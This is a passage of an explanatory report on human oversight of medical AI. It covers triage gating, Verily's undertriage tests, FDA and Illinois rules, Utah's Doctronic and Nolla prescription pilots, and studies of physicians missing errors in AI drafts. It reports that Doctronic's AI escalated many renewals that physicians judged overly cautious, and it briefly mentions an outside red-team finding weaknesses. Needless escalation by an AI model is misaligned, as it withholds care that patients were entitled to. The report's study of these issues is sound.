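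The study can't show how well the AI and the physician work together, because it has no group of physicians known to have worked alone and none known to have used the AI. The 56.8% is not a true agreement rate, because a physician who never scrolled down could still have chosen the same antibiotic. A clinic could resolve this by recording who opens the recommendations, or by showing them in a random half of visits.

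The ratings also call for caution. The raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and they read transcripts of visits that the physicians had conducted by video. More than half of the disagreements needed a third rater, and nobody tracked the patients' outcomes. Sharma, in *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality*, adds that two reasonable approaches can count as a disagreement. K Health paid for the study, and eight of the eleven authors worked there. Its employees helped extract and analyse the data and took part in the rating process. The academic and hospital authors designed the study and report full independence in interpreting it, though Cedars-Sinai is K Health's partner in the clinic. Because the sponsor was so involved, blinding the raters would have been especially valuable.

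### Supervising every chat live

At the Boston clinic that tried AMIE, Brodeur and colleagues sent each patient's AMIE transcript and a summary to the clinician before the appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned (27%), clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to review either one. These clinicians had agreed to take part in a study of the AI, so the share could well be higher in routine practice.

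In the study, which ran from April to November 2025, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients which diagnoses were possible and, if they asked, which next steps to discuss with their clinician. Nobody approved these statements in advance, but an internist followed each chat on a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The internist was to interrupt if the patient or others were at immediate risk of harm, the AI caused significant distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the internist spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

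No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 chats, which is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because clinic staff had already judged that none needed emergency care and the study excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Two other patients still had to leave the study mid-chat because they wanted to discuss a problem that differed from the reason for the visit on their chart. One problem was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health.

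Supervisors spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error of treating a past operation as upcoming. The first two remarks were about urgency, even though staff had already screened out emergencies.

Live supervision has the opposite default to g-AMIE's later authorisation, because the AI's words reach the patient even if the supervisor does nothing. It therefore depends on one person noticing problems in real time. But it is faster, so a supervisor could have sent Amy Zhang, the simulated patient with signs of internal bleeding, to hospital during the chat. Live supervision takes up physicians' time, which makes sense for a first trial with real patients, but much less for a service that is supposed to save that time.

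### Why triage is harder to gate than diagnosis

Triage is a decision about how long a patient can safely wait, and an approval queue makes the patient wait before anyone has decided. If a referral to an emergency department sits unread for two hours, the clinic has in effect undertriaged the patient for two hours, however good the referral is. A gate that fails closed, holding the referral until someone approves it, then causes the harm it is supposed to prevent.

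A clinic that sees the most urgent cases first needs a way to rank them. If the AI does the ranking, its triage takes effect before any person has approved it, and the patients it wrongly ranks as mild wait the longest. It may also be hard to find a single step to control. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) cites research in general practice showing that decisions about urgency come from the combined work of receptionists, clinicians and software.

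The AI therefore needs to be able to respond to emergencies without waiting for approval. It could tell a patient with signs of a heart attack to call an ambulance while it alerts a clinician. Reassurance and advice to stay at home would still require approval. A clinic could also show everyone the same list of warning signs at the start of the chat, which would not be individualised advice under the g-AMIE definition.

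The Cedars-Sinai ratings give another reason not to let a physician hold up an emergency referral. Among the 111 disagreements in which the AI's or the physician's decision was rated inadequate or worse, the physician's failure to refer the patient for in-person care explained the AI's better rating in 15.2% of cases. The reverse was true in only 5.9%. If physicians had needed to approve every referral, they might have blocked some that patients needed, though they would also have prevented unnecessary trips to hospital.

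Routing patients immediately leads to some overtriage, which some services already accept. NHS 111, England's national triage service, follows fixed algorithms that may send people to a higher level of care as a precaution when information is limited. Shaw and colleagues are evaluating newer AI triage tools in the NHS, where people still review the final decisions. They have not yet reported results and expect to finish by the end of January 2027.

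### How often AI misses urgent cases

The health technology company Verily tested how often its patient-facing assistant would undertriage, or recommend less urgent care than a patient needed, and the assistant failed. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which used 772 synthetic cases in which software played the patient. For each case, the assistant recommended immediate care, a nonurgent appointment or self-care. A panel of physicians, normally five per case, chose among the same options without seeing the assistant's answer. Their most common choice was the standard for judging the assistant, and ties generally went to the more urgent option.

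The researchers had set limits on error rates in advance. To pass, the assistant needed the top of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate to be below the limit.

| Error | Cases | Rate | Limit | Rate when all physicians agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case sent to less urgent care | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Nonurgent case sent to self-care | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 15% | 4.3% |
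| Case sent to more urgent care than needed | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 30% | 1.0% |

The limits depend partly on judgement because no accepted standard exists for remote triage of adults. Patwardhan and colleagues, all Verily employees, concluded that undertriage was the main problem to fix before wider use.

The assistant recommended immediate care in 378 of the 406 urgent cases, and with an immediate route, none of those patients would have had to wait for approval. It made the same recommendation in only 17 of the 364 less urgent cases, because most of its overtriage sent people to an appointment when they could have looked after themselves. However, more than half of the test cases were urgent, a far higher share than in most clinics. If only 20 of 1,000 patients were urgent, the assistant would, at the same rates, send about 19 of them and 46 others to immediate care, and miss about one urgent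 patient.

An immediate route doesn't help the urgent patients it misses. Only a quick human review could help them, and the last column of the table suggests that this would be difficult. The assistant missed 3 of the 312 urgent cases on which the physicians were unanimous, and 25 of the other 94 (27%). Since most of its misses were in cases that divided the physicians, a single physician reviewing one of them might well have agreed with the assistant.

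Results were much worse in other tests. *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* (Ranji, 2026) describes one in which ChatGPT Health, then newly released, told patients to seek care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed immediate emergency care. In another, language models gave accurate advice when they received the full case, but their accuracy dropped sharply when members of the public typed in the symptoms. People left out details or misread the replies. Verily's simulated patients stuck closely to their scripts, so its assistant could do worse with real patients.

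### American rules on who decides

Federal law in the United States regulates medical software partly according to whether a clinician can check its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device rules. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation.

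The FDA's current interpretation is in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance revised on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. It also says that automation bias increases when action is urgent. A program that suggests a particular antibiotic for a clinician to consider can stay outside active FDA oversight if it meets the other conditions and only one option is clinically appropriate. A sepsis alarm, or a program that indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre, is a device. So is software that gives its recommendations directly to patients, although under other policies the agency does not enforce its requirements for some of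 these products.

The FDA still regulates time-critical software as it did before revising its guidance in January, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency moved the time limit from the condition about supporting a professional to the one about independent review, but did not define "time critical". That is awkward for urgent care, where a clinic may not know whether a decision is time-critical until someone has triaged the patient.

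The FDA's test determines whether software counts as a device, and does not require a clinician to approve anything. It is based on what the software is designed to make possible, so a recommendation with clear reasons and sources could pass even if physicians never scrolled down to read it, as may have happened at Cedars-Sinai. For urgent decisions, though, the FDA's reasoning is sound. A clinician who has no time to check the advice is a weak safeguard, so somebody should examine the software itself.

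In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate generative AI and asked for comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a business lobby's reply, describes a proposed framework that considers both how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. An AI that could send patients to hospital without approval would probably rank high on both, even if requiring approval did more harm than good.

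A 2025 Illinois law, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI generate treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations "without review and approval by the licensed professional". The therapist remains fully responsible for the AI's output, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The Act's definition of a licensed professional does not include physicians, so as worded, the requirement does not apply to psychiatrists. The Act also does not specify how therapists must review a plan or require software that blocks unapproved ones. A practice could therefore wrongly assume that its software blocks unapproved plans and discover the mistake only after a client has received one.

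The Act also bans therapists outright from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. A therapist can approve a treatment plan before it is used, but each line of a conversation reaches the client at once. The ban on conversations applies even if a therapist watches the whole chat, as the supervisors did in Boston. The Act makes no exception for emergencies, so its ban on detecting mental states, read literally, could cover software that alerts a therapist when a client seems suicidal. Triage needs that kind of immediate escalation. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5003* (2026), a bill to exempt some research programmes, went to a House subcommittee on healthcare AI in March.

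## Utah's AI prescriptions and the staged withdrawal of physician approval

In Utah, an AI run by the company Doctronic began by needing a physician's approval for every prescription renewal, but that requirement can be lifted in stages if the AI performs well. Illinois, by contrast, bars therapists from using an AI's treatment plan until a licensed professional has approved it. Doctronic also runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with physicians for $39. Its renewal service went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state describes it as the country's first approved programme in which an AI legally takes part in renewal decisions.

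The law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah had to set some of its rules aside. It used a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a state relaxes particular rules for one company for a limited time and studies the results. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) runs the sandbox but needs the consent of the agency that enforces the rules, here the Division of Professional Licensing. The Office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. Despite its title, it is a binding contract, which the Office, the Division and Doctronic signed on 23 and 24 October 2025.

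### From request to pharmacy

Suppose a man is about to run out of metformin, a common diabetes drug. On Doctronic's website, the company must tell him that he is dealing with an AI, how it will use his data and where he can complain. He creates an account, and an outside service verifies his identity. He then photographs his pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug, dose and name, and compares the name with his verified identity. If this fails, he gets an apology and an email address for technical support.

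Next, the software checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If his doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the AI asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about his other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then applies clinical guidelines to decide whether a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days is appropriate, and if not, it escalates the case to a physician. It also escalates cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or show signs of a complication, and the patient can ask for a physician at any point.

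The AI may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It is limited to a list of about 190 drugs, and after a certain number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician, in person or by video.

### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What a physician reviews | If no physician acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | The pharmacy receives nothing |
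| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | The pharmacy receives the prescription |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards | The pharmacy receives the prescription |

Only phase one requires a physician's approval before a prescription goes through. Phase two relies on later review, and the contract sets no deadline for it. For most daily pills, a review the next morning would probably be soon enough. In phase three, a monthly review may come after the patient has finished a 30-day supply.

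A pharmacist still has to dispense the drug. Doctronic must label the prescription as coming from an AI, and the pharmacist can refer it to one of the company's physicians. But the contract does not require pharmacists to examine the AI's interview with the patient, so their check does not replace the physician's.

Outside accounts of the phases disagree with the contract and with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed directly by random sampling of about 10%. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, which summarises an analysis by health policy and law professor Michelle Mello, gives the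 contract's original figures of 250 and 1,000 patients.

Dinsmore is right about the drug classes, because the parties have amended the contract. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now leaves phase one separately, after 250 of its prescriptions and only with the Office's approval. The same page mentions no cut in phase two's reviews. In April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* also described phase two as requiring a clinician's review soon after each prescription. The 10% figure for phase two may be a misreading of phase three, or a plan that the state has not announced. If 3% of 1,000 renewals were doubtful, a full review would cover all 30 of them, while a 10% sample would cover about three.

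The amendment should keep physicians' approval in place for much longer. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, from heart drugs to contraceptives. If these are the groups the Office means, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group moves to the next stage, and the less common groups could take years. However, the amended rule counts prescriptions, while the original contract counted patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many users come straight back to renew a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may represent far fewer than 250 people.

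In July 2026, seven months after the contract was signed, the pilot was still in phase one. Physicians were reviewing every refill order, though the company expected to switch soon to fully automated refills, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story. The contract's first year ended in October, and the Office says it must decide on any extension.

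### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. A second physician looked at these cases and usually thought the request was unnecessary. At least one of the two physicians agreed with 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations.

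The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. In its data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), the state welcomes this excess caution in a new system and writes that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

In 1,000 requests at these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals and send the other 280 requests to a physician, about 87 of them unnecessarily. The first physician would question about 65 of the 720 renewals, and the second would also question about 22 of those. In phase one, all 65 get a second look before they reach a pharmacy. In phase three, the pharmacy would receive all 65, and a 5–10% sample would include only one or two of the 22 that both physicians questioned.

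The published accounts give these percentages without the number of cases, although the state had promised to share its findings publicly, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If there were 250 cases, the AI would have recommended renewal in 180, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 86% to 94%. With 50 cases, the range would be about 78% to 97%.

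Even an exact agreement rate would not show how many renewals were correct, because the reviewers judged each one on the information the AI had gathered. Suppose the man on metformin has developed kidney disease since his last appointment, and doesn't know or doesn't mention it. His dose may no longer be safe. The AI recommends renewal, the physician reads the same answers and agrees, and the case raises the agreement rate. The physicians overseeing g-AMIE had the same difficulty with symptoms the AI had never asked about.

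The procedure behind the 97% figure was also one-sided. A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could only raise the score. Nobody has reported a second review of the 91% of cases that the first physician approved. The second physicians sided with the AI in about two thirds of the cases they reviewed, which suggests that the reviewers differed a good deal. Some would probably have objected to renewals that a colleague had approved.

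*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical board, presents this variation as a point in the AI's favor, because reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects perfect agreement, since it means the AI's recommendations were about as contentious as a colleague's. But agreement between physicians is a low bar if they often disagree about when to ask for a blood test, and when two physicians disagree, neither is necessarily right.

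Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. They may well have been conscientious, but their employer stood to gain from a high agreement rate because it needs good results to leave phase one. The state's slides list an independent evaluation and outside validation of the company's data among the changes to the pilot, but give no results from either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that an outside team attacked the system and found potential weaknesses under hostile use. The Office considers harm to typical users unlikely.

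### What 250 patients can show

About three months after the launch, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. This is reassuring about common dangers, but a few hundred patients are too few to tell us much about rare ones. If a renewal causes serious harm with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest *p* compatible with seeing no serious harm is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

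With no serious harm among 250 patients, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.2%. A service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year at that rate would seriously harm 1,200 people. Nobody thinks Doctronic's rate is that high, but 250 cases without serious harm are too few to rule it out. A thousand such cases in phase two would lower the upper limit to 0.3%.

A physician approves every prescription issued during phase one, so a clean record is evidence about the AI and the physician together. The AI's own safety can be judged only from the prescriptions physicians stopped, which leaves out any errors they missed. Some harms also take months to appear. A blood pressure drug can slowly disturb the balance of salts in a patient's blood, and the patient may still feel well when the count reaches 250.

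The amendment largely fixes another weakness in the original rule. With about 190 drugs on the list, 250 patients would average little more than one per drug, and most would be renewing common, fairly safe drugs. If blood thinners accounted for 2% of renewals, the AI could have left phase one after handling only five blood thinner renewals. The amended rule requires 250 prescriptions in each group, and the 1.2% limit applies to each group separately, though only roughly when some patients contribute several prescriptions.

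A clean record may also come from an earlier version of the AI. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, now that physicians have found many escalations overly cautious. That would spare patients needless appointments, but the early cases would provide little evidence about the additional renewals. Under the contract, regular updates are expected and all patients count towards the next phase, whichever version they used. A safer rule would restart part of the count after any change that makes the AI more likely to approve renewals.

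### Who answers for a renewal

A physician's name appears on every prescription, even when no physician has looked at it. The Office says that a physician approves each refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system", and that a practitioner is therefore accountable for every order.

The contract weakens that claim, because in it the Division promises not to discipline a Doctronic clinician who relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient or another health professional. In phases two and three, the physician named on the bottle may therefore have decided nothing about the patient, and does not risk their licence for that reason. This is fair to the physician, who could not have prevented an error in a case they never saw, but the patient learns very little from the name.

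The shield seems not to cover physicians who review renewals in phase one, since they do more than let their names be used. Read literally, it also stops protecting the named prescriber once they speak to the patient. A physician with a vague worry about a renewal therefore has a small legal reason not to call the patient.

The contract suspends only the Division's own enforcement, so an injured patient can still sue the company. But that right is of little use if the company's terms of service limit what the patient can recover. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, that Doctronic's terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied any doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Dinsmore gives the price of a renewal as $4,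 so few patients would pay enough in six months to raise the cap above $200.

More than six months after the state signed the contract, the Office wanted the malpractice disclaimer removed and the other two provisions to stop applying to AI renewals, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The Office now says its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require them either to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves.

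### First prescriptions for acne

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's newer agreement with Nolla Health, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, bars the company from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Nolla must submit those terms to the Office before launch. However, the clause on patients' remedies is narrower than the one in Doctronic's agreement. It covers only physical harm and makes an exception for matters related to the relief that the state has granted.

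Nolla's AI also does more than Doctronic's. It assesses an adult's acne from facial images and other clinical data, and selects a first prescription from a set of approved treatments. Because of this larger role, the state has restricted it to creams and similar topical drugs for milder cases. It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. A mistake would usually mean irritated skin or a few weeks of ineffective treatment, so acne is a sensible condition for trying first prescriptions by AI.

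The pilot started in the autumn of 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes stages of 100 patients, then 500, then sampling, but the Office gives a different account of who reviews the prescriptions and how often.

| Stage | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First | Two independent physicians approve every prescription | One physician approves every prescription |
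| Second | Weekly review after the fact | Daily review after the fact |
| Third | Monthly audit of at least 10% | Weekly review of a sample |

The Office's description should carry more weight because the Office signed the agreement. But it covers this type of pilot in general, while the other description is specific to Nolla. It matters whether one physician or two must approve. If one physician catches 60% of errors, two working independently would catch 84%. The gain would be smaller in practice because physicians tend to miss the same hard cases. Having two physicians review every case would also show how often they disagree when neither is reacting to the other's objection. Doctronic's procedure could not show this.

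Under the Office's criteria for leaving the first stage, physicians must have agreed with at least 95% of the AI's decisions, and the AI must not have missed any case it should have blocked. Doctronic's contract lists agreement among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark. Doctronic's AI would fail a 95% standard if only the first physician's opinion counted (91% agreement) but pass if agreement with either physician were enough (97%), so a threshold also needs to specify how agreement is counted.

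An AI with a true agreement rate of 92% would still score 95 or more out of 100 by chance about 18% of the time. The Office refers to "hundreds of cases" before a pilot can advance. That many cases would reduce the risk, but they are hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients unless each patient receives several prescriptions. If none of the 100 suffers serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 3%.

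On 8 October 2026, Nolla's one-year pilot, which ends on 5 October 2027, was only days old, and August AI's pilot for refills and Expect Fitness's pilot for pelvic floor therapy had not begun. Legion Health has an agreement to renew psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes physician review of Legion's first 250 requests and immediate escalation for suicidal thoughts, pregnancy or signs of mania.

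### The medical board's demand and the case for access

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board advises the Division on licensing physicians, and it learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. Its main clinical argument was that renewing a prescription is a medical decision. Each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and patients who renew without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians also objects to any AI that approves renewals without a physician's review at the time.

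The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day, replying that physicians were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. This was a reasonable answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it did not address the board's larger worry, because the contract later removes that review of every renewal. In May, Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) made the same point about staged pilots, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The Office and the board have since formed a joint working group, and the state has asked the board, in its slides, to help assess about 40 new proposals.

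The case for the pilot is that many patients have no physician to review their renewals, and an AI could cut a wait of weeks to minutes. According to Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the contract, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. In its May memorandum, the Office cites estimates that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that failure to take prescribed drugs is linked to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Pavelle attributes about 30% of that failure to friction in getting a prescription, including cost, which an AI renewal only partly addresses. The Office said in the spring that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

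The company wants to move beyond phase one because of the cost of physician review. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour, a $4 fee pays for two minutes. A careful review of a patient on several drugs takes longer, so the fee covers the cost only if physicians skip most cases or skim them.

Much of the disagreement is about how much an AI needs to know about a patient before renewing a drug. Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, but it does not reliably show blood tests, new diagnoses or a specialist's decision to stop a drug. In its memorandum, the Office concedes that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what Doctronic treats, but argues that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information than this. Busy clinics approve them from a queue, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they don't know, and a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency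 refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

This is a good argument against holding the AI to a standard that few clinics meet, but a weaker one for removing the physician. A pharmacist's emergency refill supplies a patient until a prescriber is available, whereas Doctronic's renewals can replace the prescriber for months.

The Office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full health record or hold a free video visit before any renewal. It instead required the company only to recommend one or the other, and to record the reason if the patient declines. It reasoned that the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a drug on the list. The memorandum also proposes requiring blood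 tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and current laboratory values for those on certain blood thinners. When the reviewing physicians hesitated over a renewal, they sometimes asked for a missing laboratory result.

The drug-by-drug safeguards in the same memorandum are more convincing. A patient on a blood thinner would first answer questions about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. Physicians would again have to approve renewals at fixed intervals for the drugs that are most dangerous to renew without checks, while someone with hay fever could keep renewing a nasal spray. The Office has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, and butalbital,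 an ingredient in some headache pills.

### Federal law

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unclear whether the AI in Nolla's pilot is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. The same questions apply to Doctronic, whose executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But the FDA regulates devices, which generally include software that advises patients directly.

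The question about prescribers becomes more pressing in later phases. While a physician approves each renewal, a licensed human makes the decision. In phase two, the prescription still carries a name, but no licensed human has made that decision. For now, the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), another edition of the July story. That lets the pilot continue, but it is not permission, and the agency could change its mind.

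ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a bill in Congress from Representative David Schweikert of Arizona that would let an AI count as a prescriber if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved it. Doctronic has Utah's authorisation, but its executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA approval.

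## AI-drafted replies to patients and the errors reviewers miss

More than 100 American health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Human approval of AI drafts is therefore far more routine there than in Utah's prescription pilots. Patients send the messages through a patient portal, a website or app where they can also see their records. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that portal messages rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and have stayed at about that level. They also report that clinicians often answer these messages outside working hours.

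Suppose a mother writes that her eight-year-old son has been vomiting since last night, is very thirsty and keeps going to the toilet. A language model drafts a reply saying that he probably has a stomach bug and should rest and take small sips of water. The clinician can send the draft, edit it or write a new reply, and the mother receives nothing until the clinician sends something. The software enforces this approval step, but it can only check that a clinician clicked "send", not whether the clinician considered diabetes, which can also cause these symptoms.

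In everyday use, clinicians ignore most of the drafts. In the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians typically used 12% to 20% of them. In one pilot, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate of use, 19.4%, among 75 professionals at a New York health system. The software there drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had more to read.

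The drafts don't reliably save time either. In one pilot, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and wrote longer messages. In another, physicians' times did not change, but they reported less exhaustion. Physicians may spend more time editing a draft than writing the reply themselves, according to an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

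These clinicians did not approve every draft they saw, but a clinician who uses few drafts can still miss the errors in those few. The pilots measured how often clinicians used the drafts and how long they took, but not how many errors they missed. To count missed errors, researchers need to know where the errors are.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues put errors into the drafts themselves, in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-generated draft replies, and edited the drafts until they were ready to send. Four drafts contained errors:

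- a typo in the name of a drug
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin, and it can kill within days. The mother's message above is modelled on that case.

| Result | Physicians, out of 20 |
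|---|---|
| Missed any given error | At least 13 |
| Sent a given faulty draft with no edits at all | 7 to 9 |
| Noticed the child's ketoacidosis | 5 |
| Corrected all four errors | 1 |
| Found the drafts helpful | 19 |
| Trusted the AI's performance | 18 |
| Said the drafts reduced their cognitive workload | 16 |
| Thought the drafts were safe to use | 15 |
| Thought the drafts were accurate | 14 |

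On average, physicians missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts. For each faulty draft, at least four physicians edited the text but left the error in. A clinic that judges reviewers by how often they edit drafts, which is easy to log, would have counted those physicians as careful.

In the first section's invented example, the gate would be worth about $11 a case with a correction rate of one third, compared with $51 at 60%. The rough estimate of the correction rate for g-AMIE's overseers was 37%, close to one third.

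According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, since complacency grows as a system becomes more reliable. If so, reviewers of a better model will see fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, and a clinician who encounters one serious error in 300 drafts has far less reason to keep looking.

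The simulation was small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the true share among similar physicians could be from about 41% to 85%. The patients were fictitious, and a doctor who knows a real child might worry sooner. Tired doctors also miss things without AI, and because all 20 physicians worked from drafts, the simulation can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written the replies themselves.

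The errors were plausible, though. In another simulation, included in Hu and colleagues' review, radiation oncologists judged that about 7% of AI-drafted replies to hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

A randomised trial can measure how much harm wrong advice does, because chance alone decides who receives it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one conducted in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

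Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed set also lowered the share of cases with a correct first-choice diagnosis from 90.5% to 76.1%.

The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, and in three of them both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Participants also didn't have to look at the AI's advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

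However, some of the gap must come from good advice helping one group. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't separate that effect from bad advice misleading the other group.

*Augmentation or erosion* recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

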